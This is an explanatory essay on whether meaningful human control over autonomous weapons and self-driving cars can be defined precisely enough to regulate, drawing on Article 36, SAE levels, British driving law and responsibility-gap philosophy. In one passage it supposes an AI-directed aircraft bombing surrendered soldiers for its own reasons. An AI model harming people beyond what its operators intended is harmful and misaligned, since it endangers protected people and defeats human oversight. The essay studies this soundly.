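# Can meaningful human control be specified precisely enough to regulate autonomous systems?

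## What meaningful human control means and what a regulation would need

Meaningful human control is control over an autonomous system that is good enough to make it fair to hold people responsible for what the system does. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, carries out a task without a human deciding each action. The idea began in debates about weapons and has since spread to cars, medical software and other uses of artificial intelligence. It has wide support, but it is much less clear whether anyone can define it precisely enough for an authority to check compliance and act against violators.

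The SMArt 155, a sensor-fused artillery shell, arguably already fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal controls over weapons, describes how such shells operate. A commander chooses a target area shortly before launch. The shell's sensors then search that area for objects that match a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell homes in on the first match and detonates. Lorries, tractors and school buses also have warm engines, and after launch the commander cannot influence which object the shell selects.

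SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a reference document from an association of vehicle engineers, gives the example of a system that drives a car on a motorway and works only where the lane lines are clearly visible. If the lines fade briefly, the system keeps going using a digital map or the vehicle ahead. If they stay hidden for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

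*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) points out that the fear with autonomous weapons is that humans will lose control over life-and-death decisions, whereas many people in transport see removing the human driver as the main benefit of autonomous vehicles. A definition of control that suits both has to allow for this difference.

### Where the phrase came from

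Article 36 coined the phrase in April 2013, in a critique of British policy on armed drones. A minister had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors, and held that this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the minister's promise excluded very little, since some human always sets some parameters of a mission. The organisation therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and named three requirements:

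- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects.
- **Action.** A human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The phrase "human control" was applied to weapons before "meaningful" was added to it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), finds the idea in a 2010 statement by arms-control experts and a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. "Meaningful human control" was the newer phrase, and it was a major theme by May 2014, when states first met to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional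 Weapons (CCW).

Article 36 (2016) later derived the word "meaningful" from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, doesn't exercise control in any substantive sense. Human control must therefore be substantial, and "meaningful" names that threshold but doesn't specify where it lies. Article 36 conceded that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone defined what they require. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition.

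There is also no agreement on what humans should control. Many speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR warned that control over a weapon system, over its critical functions (such as selecting and attacking targets) and over each attack are separate demands. For example, a commander who uses a sensor-fused shell chooses the place and time of the attack, and so can fairly claim to control it, but does not control which vehicle the shell selects and hits.

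### Why a person "in the loop" is not enough

Requiring a person "in the loop" means that the system cannot complete its task without some human input. This is not enough to secure human control, because the person may give that input without knowing or considering what they are approving. Article 36 gave the example of someone who presses the fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. In a statement at the CCW talks, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, the United States similarly said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. The American delegation concluded that "judgment" is a better word than "control", because an operator might control every aspect of a weapon without exercising judgment.

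Human control can fail in ways other than reflex. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account of the idea, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. The tracing condition requires someone to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. The paper observes that a person may be present and able to influence part of a process, but not the parts that matter more morally. The person may also lack information or options, or may have real causal influence but be in no psychological state to use it well, or be mistaken about what the system can do.

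Suppose a car is driving itself on the motorway when an alert sounds, and the person in the driver's seat looks up from a film. The steering wheel is within reach, but they may not know what prompted the alert, may have too little time to avoid the lorry ahead, or may wrongly assume that the car will brake anyway.

A person can have meaningful control over a weapon while far from the events it affects. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) consider a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot decides using only information from sensors and processors, perhaps within seconds, and computers then guide the missile. They count this as meaningful control, and a definition that excluded it would rule out much ordinary military practice. Some people go further, arguing that careful design and reliable, predictable functioning can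 provide enough control without anyone approving each target, a view that UNIDIR records without endorsing. If they are right, control does not require a person in the loop. A regulator could easily check for one, but the check would show little about whether the system is under meaningful control.

### Control, responsibility and liability

"Control" can mean just causal control, which a person has over an outcome when their deliberate actions make a substantial difference to it, even if they don't understand what will follow. The commander who launches the shell has causal control, and so does the person who switches on the motorway system.

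Moral responsibility, in the sense that makes blame fair, also requires that the person was able to know what they were doing and able to respond to reasons for doing something else. We don't blame someone for an outcome they couldn't have foreseen, even if they caused it.

Legal liability is a matter of what a court may impose, and its conditions depend on the kind of liability:

- **Strict liability** requires no fault. It is enough that the defendant did the prohibited thing or caused the harm.
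- **Negligence** requires conduct below a standard of reasonable care. Courts set that standard from outside, by asking what a careful person would have known and done, so a defendant's actual ignorance or inexperience is usually no excuse.
- **Serious criminal liability**, for murder or a war crime, usually requires knowledge or intention, together with the capacity and the opportunity to act otherwise.

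Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw the line more simply, tying tort and strict liability to causal control and criminal responsibility typically to knowledge and capacity. The exceptions include speeding, which is a crime in Britain whether or not the driver knew the car's speed, and careless driving, which need not be deliberate. Even learners may be prosecuted for careless driving if they fall short of the standard, according to *Careless or Inconsiderate Driving (Road Traffic Act 1988 section 3)*, a barrister's guide.

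The distinction matters because a legislature can always make somebody liable. It could, for example, require the manufacturer to pay for every crash that happens while the motorway system is driving. Victims would get their money, but nobody would have any more control over the car. But if a court blames or seriously punishes a person who lacked the relevant knowledge and capacity, the result may be unfair and also, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn, hard to enforce. Meaningful human control is meant to supply the conditions for this more demanding sort of responsibility, so a rule that merely names a liable party doesn't deliver it.

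### How engineers divide the driving task

SAE International strongly discourages saying that a driver or a system "has control" of a car, because "control" has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. Its taxonomy instead divides up the driving task, which includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination or the route.

At Level 0 the human performs the whole task. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, while the driver supervises and does the rest. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire task for sustained periods, and the engineers call it an automated driving system. Levels 1 to 4 apply within an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, that the makers designed the system for. Level 5 has no such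 limits.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the system fails or leaves its domain. A Level 3 system issues a transition demand, which SAE calls a "request to intervene", and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without help. The motorway car with the faded lane lines is at Level 3, which is probably the most awkward level for human control because the user need not watch the road but must be ready to drive.

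The levels are useful to a regulator mainly as vocabulary. SAE International states that its document imposes no requirements, and that no complete set of tests could verify a system's level. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they intend the system and the user to do. The level therefore shows who is supposed to act, but not whether that person can. For example, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user" under the taxonomy.

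### Four questions for an enforceable duty

To enforce a duty, an authority has to know whom the duty binds, what observable conduct or property it requires, what threshold applies, and what evidence shows a breach. Two British driving laws specify these points in very different ways, and courts routinely apply both. The last column of the table covers the same points for Article 36's original proposal.

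| | Speed limit | Driving with due care | Article 36's proposal of April 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound | Anyone driving a motor vehicle on a road | Anyone driving a mechanically propelled vehicle on a road or other public place | The operator and others responsible for the attack |
| Conduct or property | The vehicle's speed | The way the person drives | Having information, starting the attack by a positive action, answering for the outcome |
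| Threshold | A number, such as 30 mph | What one would expect of a competent and careful driver | "Adequate" information, with no level given |
| Evidence of breach | Typically a device's record | Testimony or footage, which a court compares with the standard | Not specified |

Speeding law is specific even about proof. Section 89 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 bars a conviction that rests solely on one witness's opinion that the driver was too fast. A provision quoted in a judgment published by The National Archives allows a prescribed device's record, with a signed certificate, to serve as evidence. In another case in The National Archives, a driver recorded by camera at 36 mph in a 30 mph area objected that nothing corroborated the reading. The limit already settled how fast was too fast, so the dispute was about the measurement.

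In a prosecution for driving without due care, that debate decides the case. The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines the offence as driving that falls below what "would be expected of a competent and careful driver", and courts apply the test to the particular case. Tailgating and lane hogging can qualify, according to *Driving without due care and attention*, a guide from the motoring organisation The AA. The more serious offence, under the *Meaning of dangerous driving*, requires driving "far below" the same standard, where the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver. The two offences differ in degree, with no numerical threshold between them. Cycling UK's *Why should the Government review road traffic offences in full?* calls both definitions unfit for purpose. Still, open wording covers conduct that a list of prohibited acts would miss, such as driving at a lawful 29 mph through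 thick fog.

The easiest part of Article 36's proposal to enforce is the requirement that a human take a positive action to start an attack, since a log of the firing switch would show whether someone had done so. But a person who presses the button whenever a light comes on also meets that requirement. The requirement for adequate information rules this person out, but the proposal sets no threshold for how much information is adequate.

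Sources disagree about how much a precise definition matters. Horowitz and Scharre fear that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" will be a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to resolve the issues and, at worst, leads to flawed policy. UNIDIR suggests that a precise definition may be unnecessary, since treaties on the conduct of war already rely on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that political processes depend on ambiguity but that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context.

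Firlej and Taeihagh argue that governments keep broad policies general on purpose, so that the policies can survive changing circumstances and specialised agencies can settle technical matters in detailed rules. If so, a vague phrase in a broad policy does little harm as long as an agency has the authority and knowledge to make it specific. The due-care offence suggests that even detailed rules may be unnecessary where courts share an understanding of competent conduct. Generations of ordinary driving have given them that understanding for motorists, but they have much less to guide them in judging a commander who uses a sensor-fused shell, or someone who is twenty minutes into a film when the car prompts them to take over.

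## The responsibility gap and the case against it

The main argument for meaningful human control is that, without it, an autonomous system could do serious harm for which someone should be responsible but nobody can fairly be held responsible. This is called a responsibility gap. If such gaps are real and bad, legislators have a reason to require meaningful human control, or to ban systems that humans cannot control in this way. If not, an ordinary safety standard may be enough.

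### Machines that learn

The idea comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. For a candle, common knowledge takes the place of the manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle has reason to expect that. Responsibility depends on control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

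Sometimes nobody has control over what a machine does. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He then gives the vehicle software that films the terrain, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose a route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correct, and that the choice of route depended on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars.

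Matthias thinks programmers have been losing control in stages. In an expert system, which stores its knowledge as explicit rules, an engineer can find a faulty rule and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so engineers can test its behaviour but cannot read that knowledge from the weights. A system that learns by trial and error may keep learning after installation, so earlier tests go out of date, and it has to make some errors to improve. In one of his examples, lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower leave an executive waiting for half an hour.

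Matthias thinks adding a human supervisor often won't help, because the machine may act too fast or know more than the supervisor does. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist would be pointless if a senior pathologist had to check every result. Still, he thinks society cannot do without such machines, and that moral practice and legislation will have to adapt.

### Weapons that choose

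Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war and reaches a harsher conclusion. He describes an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine hasn't malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps the burden of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify it. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the machine's attack.

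The programmers may have warned the army about the machine's limitations, and the machine is autonomous partly because it can make choices they did not predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more plausible candidate. Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and he would say the same of an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because its orders influence what it does without determining it. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander.

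The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires a being whose suffering would matter to us. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a person in danger, which using machines was meant to avoid. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this worry about punishing machines the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

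Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some harms that a learning system causes, no designer, operator or commander had that control and foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Some of these harms still call for someone to be responsible.

It follows that some harms call for a responsible person and have none. Without the last premise, the argument would show only that accidents happen. The loss of the Mars vehicle fits the other three premises, but it doesn't call for a responsible person. Sparrow defends the last premise for war by appealing to respect. He says that killing enemies when nobody will accept responsibility for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.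 There is also a practical reason for the premise, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people responsible.

Sparrow adds that it is wrong to use a weapon whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, though he allows for occasional deaths in war for which nobody is responsible. He says weapons that merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical question, so his argument probably doesn't apply to the sensor-fused shell. He grants that human approval of each strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to push the human out of the decision. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) describes similar pressure today, with competition from China feeding American fears that hesitation is a liability.

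A regulator is more likely to face a less dramatic case. Suppose an army buys an autonomous weapon that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them. In trials, about one attack in a thousand hits a civilian vehicle, while human crews make that mistake about twice as often. The maker discloses the error rate, and the defence ministry approves the weapon. A commander checks the area for civilians and then uses the weapon within the approved limits. It misidentifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle and kills the farmer driving it.

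Everyone followed procedure, and nobody could have predicted that the weapon would strike this tractor. If the weapon had kept learning in the field, Matthias would find a responsibility gap. For Sparrow, the commander is responsible if the weapon is just fallible, as with artillery, but nobody is responsible if it chooses its targets in some fuller sense.

### What exactly is missing

There are several kinds of responsibility, and someone could bear some of them for the farmer's death even if no one bears the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow dealt only with the gap in culpability, and that there are at least three more. The last column of this table applies their definitions to the farmer's death.

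| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the farmer's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The commander cannot tell the family why the weapon attacked a tractor |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | The ministry cannot explain its approval to parliament, because a contractor's analysts made the choices that mattered |
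| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers measured overall accuracy, and nobody thought it their job to ask what local tractors look like |

Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car, which may involve a driver, a carmaker, several software firms, data from other drivers, and agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. Each person or organization may contribute to an avoidable crash and still have a legitimate excuse. Bureaucracies and companies had this "problem of many hands" long before artificial intelligence. Artificial intelligence makes it worse by adding systems that even their designers may be unable to explain.

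The two gaps in accountability are probably the easiest for a regulator to narrow. A law could require the maker to store the sensor data from every attack, and the ministry to publish the test results and its reasons for approval. An inspector can check whether they have done so. It is much harder to write a rule that ensures someone will deserve blame.

Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that many legal and moral philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more of the harm, people will more often look for such a wrongdoer and find none, since robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for blame. Danaher expects this "retribution gap" to be much harder to close than the gaps in legal liability that others have discussed. A payment from the ministry would compensate the farmer's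 family but would not give them anyone to punish.

Still, wanting to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment. If nobody acted wrongly, the family needs a truthful explanation, and blaming someone anyway would be unjust. The retribution gap is a good reason to expect public anger, and perhaps a search for scapegoats, but it is weaker evidence that justice has not been done.

### Does the commander really lack control?

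One reply to the argument is that the commander chose to send the weapon, even without choosing the tractor as its target. The reply uses a demanding definition of control: a person controls an outcome if it would occur whenever they gave a certain order in similar circumstances, and would not occur if they didn't. By this definition, the commander did not control the attack on the tractor, because the weapon might not have attacked it in slightly different circumstances. But the commander did control whether people in the area faced any risk from the weapon, because the risk existed only if the commander gave the order. On this view, the commander is responsible for imposing the risk and must answer for that decision, even though the farmer's death was unexpected.

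The commander could also foresee the risk, since the error rate was known. Matthias rejects this kind of answer, arguing that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best, errors are still possible, so the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible. That conclusion seems hasty, because we blame a driver who overtakes on a blind bend for taking the chance, even though the driver doesn't know whether a car is coming.

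Matthias's argument is stronger for machines that keep changing. If the weapon goes on learning after its trials, the one-in-a-thousand figure may no longer hold, and the commander no longer knows what risk the order imposes. A regulator could address this fairly directly by forbidding changes after approval or requiring new trials after each one.

A defender of the responsibility gap can accept all this and still argue that, although someone must answer to the family, no one is culpable. Someone who takes a reasonable risk has to explain the decision when it goes badly, and perhaps apologise, but does not deserve blame. Whether this gap in culpability matters depends on whether the farmer's death calls for blame at all.

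Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, go further, arguing that a weapon's near-autonomy never excuses the people who deploy it. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. When the Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings the children committed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, such as letting a learner driver drive alone, is negligence, and negligent people are responsible for what results.

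This is a good answer to Sparrow's own example, because an army that fields a machine capable of deciding to bomb prisoners has given a weapon to something unfit to use it. The answer doesn't settle the farmer's case, though. That weapon passed its trials and made fewer mistakes than human crews, so it is hard to call its use negligent.

Responsibility might also be spread over several people. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Ranks and written orders do make it clearer who decided what than in a loose network of companies. But dividing responsibility among the commander, the ministry and the maker doesn't help if each has a good excuse for their part.

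Existing criminal law would not fill the gap either. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if the superiors knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In the farmer's case, no subordinate committed a crime, and the commander took the precautions the procedure required.

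Filler thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use autonomous systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. If so, the theory of the responsibility gap could itself do some harm, since a commander who believes nobody can be responsible for what a weapon does has less reason to be careful with it.

### How much error is tolerable?

Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level, but they do not promise that it will never fall. If someone drives a 7-ton lorry over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and the inspector probably is too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, and guarding against such floods would have wasted resources, nobody is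 to blame for the deaths, because nobody failed to do anything they should have done.

For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they are reliable enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of the malaria drug mefloquine. If the drug should cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand, one patient's hallucinations don't show that it falls short. Only figures for many patients could show that. The manufacturer may owe this patient compensation without being to blame. Simpson and Müller want regulators to treat autonomous weapons the same way, by setting a required reliability and licensing only the weapons that meet it. They accept that nobody will then be to blame for some deaths, but argue that this can be morally permissible.

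The obvious objection is that people choose to cross bridges, whereas civilians in a war zone don't consent to autonomous weapons. An army that uses them may also shift risk from its own soldiers to the other side's civilians. To answer this, Simpson and Müller compare ways of protecting 20 million people, each of whom starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. They take part of the example from the philosopher James Lenman.

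| Policy | Resulting risk of death | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people and endanger the rest | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
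| Quarter everyone's risk | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Endangering a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it is objectionable because a million people face five times their original risk for the sake of the others. Removing the risk for half the population is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think this second policy is acceptable if there is no way to quarter everyone's risk instead. Autonomous weapons could distribute risk in the same way, since soldiers who stay at home would face none and the enemy's civilians would face less than human soldiers would pose.

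They therefore set two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technologically feasible. If the weapon that killed the farmer met both, his death was a tragedy for which nobody is to blame. If the ministry turned down a feasible sensor that would have recognised tractors, the weapon failed the second condition and the ministry is probably to blame.

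The first condition is harder to meet than the trial results suggest. A weapon that endangers no soldiers is easier to use, so an army may use it more. If human crews make 100 attacks a year and hit a civilian vehicle once in every 500, they can be expected to make 0.2 such mistakes a year. If the weapon makes 1,000 attacks a year with half the error rate, the expected number is 1. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that their argument doesn't answer a serious related objection, which is that such weapons may make war itself more likely.

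An average can also conceal who bears the risk. Simpson and Müller accept that precautions must be justifiable to each person affected. Suppose the weapon is better than human crews at recognising buses and cars but worse at recognising tractors. Civilians as a whole would be safer, but farmers would be in more danger, like the endangered minority in the table. A regulator who accepted the argument would need error rates for different kinds of civilian vehicle, terrain and weather, as well as the single figure of one in a thousand.

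Sparrow could reply that statistics don't address his objection, because he thinks the dead are owed respect. Simpson and Müller answer that whether a way of killing is disrespectful depends largely on convention. People no longer regard artillery as an insult to those it kills, and they may get used to robots too. That is a fair prediction, but it doesn't show that the objection was mistaken, since people can get used to things that are wrong.

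Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a different criticism, classing Simpson and Müller as "deflationists" who underestimate both how new the technology is and the gaps in accountability and active responsibility. A weapon could meet its required error rate even if nobody could explain any particular attack. So even if the standard settles the question of blame in the farmer's case, his family may still have no explanation.

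### Do the gaps exist, and are they bad?

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) lists Tigard, Simpson and Müller among those who dispute that responsibility gaps exist, that they matter, or that they are new. One argument against their existence is that holding people responsible involves more than blaming them. The farmer's family can demand an explanation, an apology or a change in the army's practice, and they can direct at least one of these demands at someone. But this argument widens the meaning of "responsible", so it won't reassure anyone worried specifically about culpability.

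Other critics accept that gaps exist but question what is bad about them. If nobody deserves blame for the farmer's death, then blaming nobody is the right response. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do identify some bad effects. Designers and operators who expect to escape blame have less incentive to take care, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people may find it harder to make sense of their moral feelings about accidents. But safety standards and compensation schemes, for example, can address the first two effects without anyone being to blame. And if a machine saves many lives, it may be worth accepting that nobody will be to blame for a few deaths.

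Sparrow would not accept that trade, because he thinks we owe responsibility to the people we kill. He does allow for accidents for which no one is responsible, and the farmer's death looks like one. He would have to answer that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, no one is responsible for any of the deaths it causes, including those of legitimate targets. His case therefore depends heavily on what it means for a weapon to "really choose", and he admits he has no full account of this. *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) doubts that "responsibility" is the right tool for these problems and calls for a more differentiated moral vocabulary.

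A third group of critics would replace the responsibility gap with a "control gap". They argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is blameless if the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. If the risk was too high, the people who designed, built or approved the machine are indirectly to blame. So there is never a harm for which someone should be blamed but no one can be. For these critics, the real problem is that a machine may steer its own behaviour less well than it should, given the reasons and facts it ought to respond to, and they call this shortfall the control gap.

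In the farmer's case, these critics would ask whether the weapon should have been able to tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. If so, there was a control gap, and the blame lies with the designers, the maker or the ministry. A defender of responsibility gaps can reply that a machine may fall short even though everyone who worked on it did all that could reasonably be asked, for instance because nobody yet knew how to test for the flaw. The critics would have to call that harm blameless too, although the machine was more dangerous than it should have been. Some people will still call this a responsibility gap. But asking about control instead of blame is useful to a regulator, because a machine's behaviour can be tested before anyone gets hurt.

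### Accepting responsibility and assigning liability

Some philosophers suggest that if nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, a person of high enough standing, such as a general, could accept responsibility for it in advance. People already take on obligations voluntarily, for example by making promises. A general who accepted responsibility would owe the farmer's family an explanation, an apology and perhaps compensation, despite having had no control over the attack.

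Accepting responsibility would not make the general guilty of anything. For the same reason, a court should not convict an innocent person who offers to take the blame for someone else's crime. Accepting responsibility can create duties to explain and make amends, which helps with accountability, but it cannot create fault, so it does not help with culpability or retribution.

To guard against nobody volunteering, the law could forbid the use of an autonomous weapon until a senior person has signed for it. Compliance would be very easy to check, but the signature would mean little if the signatory had to give it or did not understand the weapon. A better rule would require a signatory with the authority to refuse deployment. That person would have real control over whether civilians face the risk, so they would be answerable for more than having volunteered.

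Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and concludes that the makers and operators of learning machines can have neither for what they couldn't predict. This is wrong as a general claim about liability, because legislators can assign liability to whomever they choose, whether or not that party consents. A strict liability statute could make a defence ministry pay for every civilian its autonomous weapon kills, however unpredictable the death.

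Such a rule would settle who compensates the farmer's family. It could also give the ministry a reason to reduce errors below the required level, since each error would cost it money. Simpson and Müller favour a standard that morally permits some mistakes, but they note that strict legal liability for every mistake might do much to reduce unjust deaths. The incentive may be weaker for a ministry, which pays with taxpayers' money, than for a company, which pays out of its profits.

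Liability alone leaves the other gaps open. The family would have the money but might not have an explanation, and the ministry's payment would not mean anyone had done wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for proposals that revise liability rules without saying how moral and social practices should change. Punishing the commander just to have someone to punish would be the injustice to officers that Sparrow warns of.

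### What the law would have to do

Each position in the debate supports a different legal measure, and each measure would give an authority something different to check. Some authors do not propose legislation, so parts of this table are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Legal measure | What an authority would have to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning machines are indispensable but leave a gap (Matthias) | New liability rules that do not depend on control | Whether the machine caused the harm |
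| Weapons that choose their own targets leave nobody responsible (Sparrow) | A ban on using them | Whether a weapon really chooses its targets |
| Commanders control the risk | A duty on commanders to know the error rate and limit the weapon's use | What the commander knew and ordered |
| Some error is tolerable (Simpson and Müller) | Licensing under a safety standard | Whether civilians face less risk than from human forces, and as little as is feasible |
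| The real problem is a control gap | A safety standard for the machine's behaviour | Whether the machine performs well enough in tests |
| Gaps matter only for their effects | Strict liability together with a safety standard | Whether the machine caused the harm, and whether it met the standard |
| Someone can accept responsibility voluntarily | No deployment without a senior person's signed acceptance | Whether that person signed and was free to refuse |
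| There are at least four gaps (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci) | A duty to design for meaningful human control, alongside liability rules | Whether particular people can understand, explain and influence what the system does |

Sparrow's position would be the hardest to enforce as it stands. He says that the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious", and that the category of machines that concerns him has no clear boundary at either end. An inspector could not use these descriptions to tell a prohibited weapon from a permitted one. A ban on weapons that attack without human approval of each target would be much easier to apply, but it would also cover the sensor-fused shell, which his argument does not apply to.

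A safety standard is easier to specify because it can set an error rate and a method of testing. If the weapon in the farmer's case had met such a standard, the authority would have found no breach, and the commander would not have broken the law even without knowing how the weapon recognised its targets. Anyone who finds that unsatisfactory wants the law to require more than low risk. The law would then need a duty of control that specifies what the weapon must respond to and what the people in charge of it must understand.

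## The tracking condition and the reasons a system must respond to

The tracking condition is the half of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account that concerns how a system behaves. It requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the effects. The two philosophers built the condition from two older theories, one of responsibility for actions and one of knowledge. Both depend on what would happen in situations other than the actual one, which is the main reason the condition is hard to check.

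### Responding to reasons

The theory of responsibility comes from a 1998 work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have *guidance control* over it. This requires the process that led to the action to be reason-responsive, meaning that it would yield a different action if there were strong reason for one. The process must also be the person's own, a requirement that became the basis of the tracing condition.

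Guidance control depends on how the process that actually produced the action is disposed to work. It does not require that the person could have brought about a different outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who could safely rescue someone in the street and knows this would be right, but stays indoors because the phobia makes it extremely difficult to act on a reason they fully accept.

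The full definition, which Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, quote and explain, calls for "moderate" responsiveness and has two parts:

- **Receptivity.** The process recognises reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that an outsider who knew the person's values and beliefs could understand.
- **Reactivity.** In at least one possible situation, the process would react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

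Receptivity is fairly demanding. Suppose a man sees that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but wouldn't see a price of $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason not to buy it. He has noticed one reason without understanding why it is a reason.

Reactivity is much easier to satisfy. Coates and Swenson imagine Marcia, who is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport, although she knows she promised to. She would have left her flat for a million dollars, or if it had caught fire. That is enough for reactivity, so she is responsible to some degree, though less than a man who broke the same promise because he wanted to watch a favourite film.

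Several philosophers think this requirement is too weak. According to *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), Alfred Mele objected that the theory would make even an extreme agoraphobic responsible for staying indoors. Michael McKenna proposed requiring a reaction in more than one situation. But requiring more situations doesn't help if the pattern of reactions is absurd, as McKenna acknowledges with the case of someone who would help a man in need only if he wore a Yankees cap, had just sung a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

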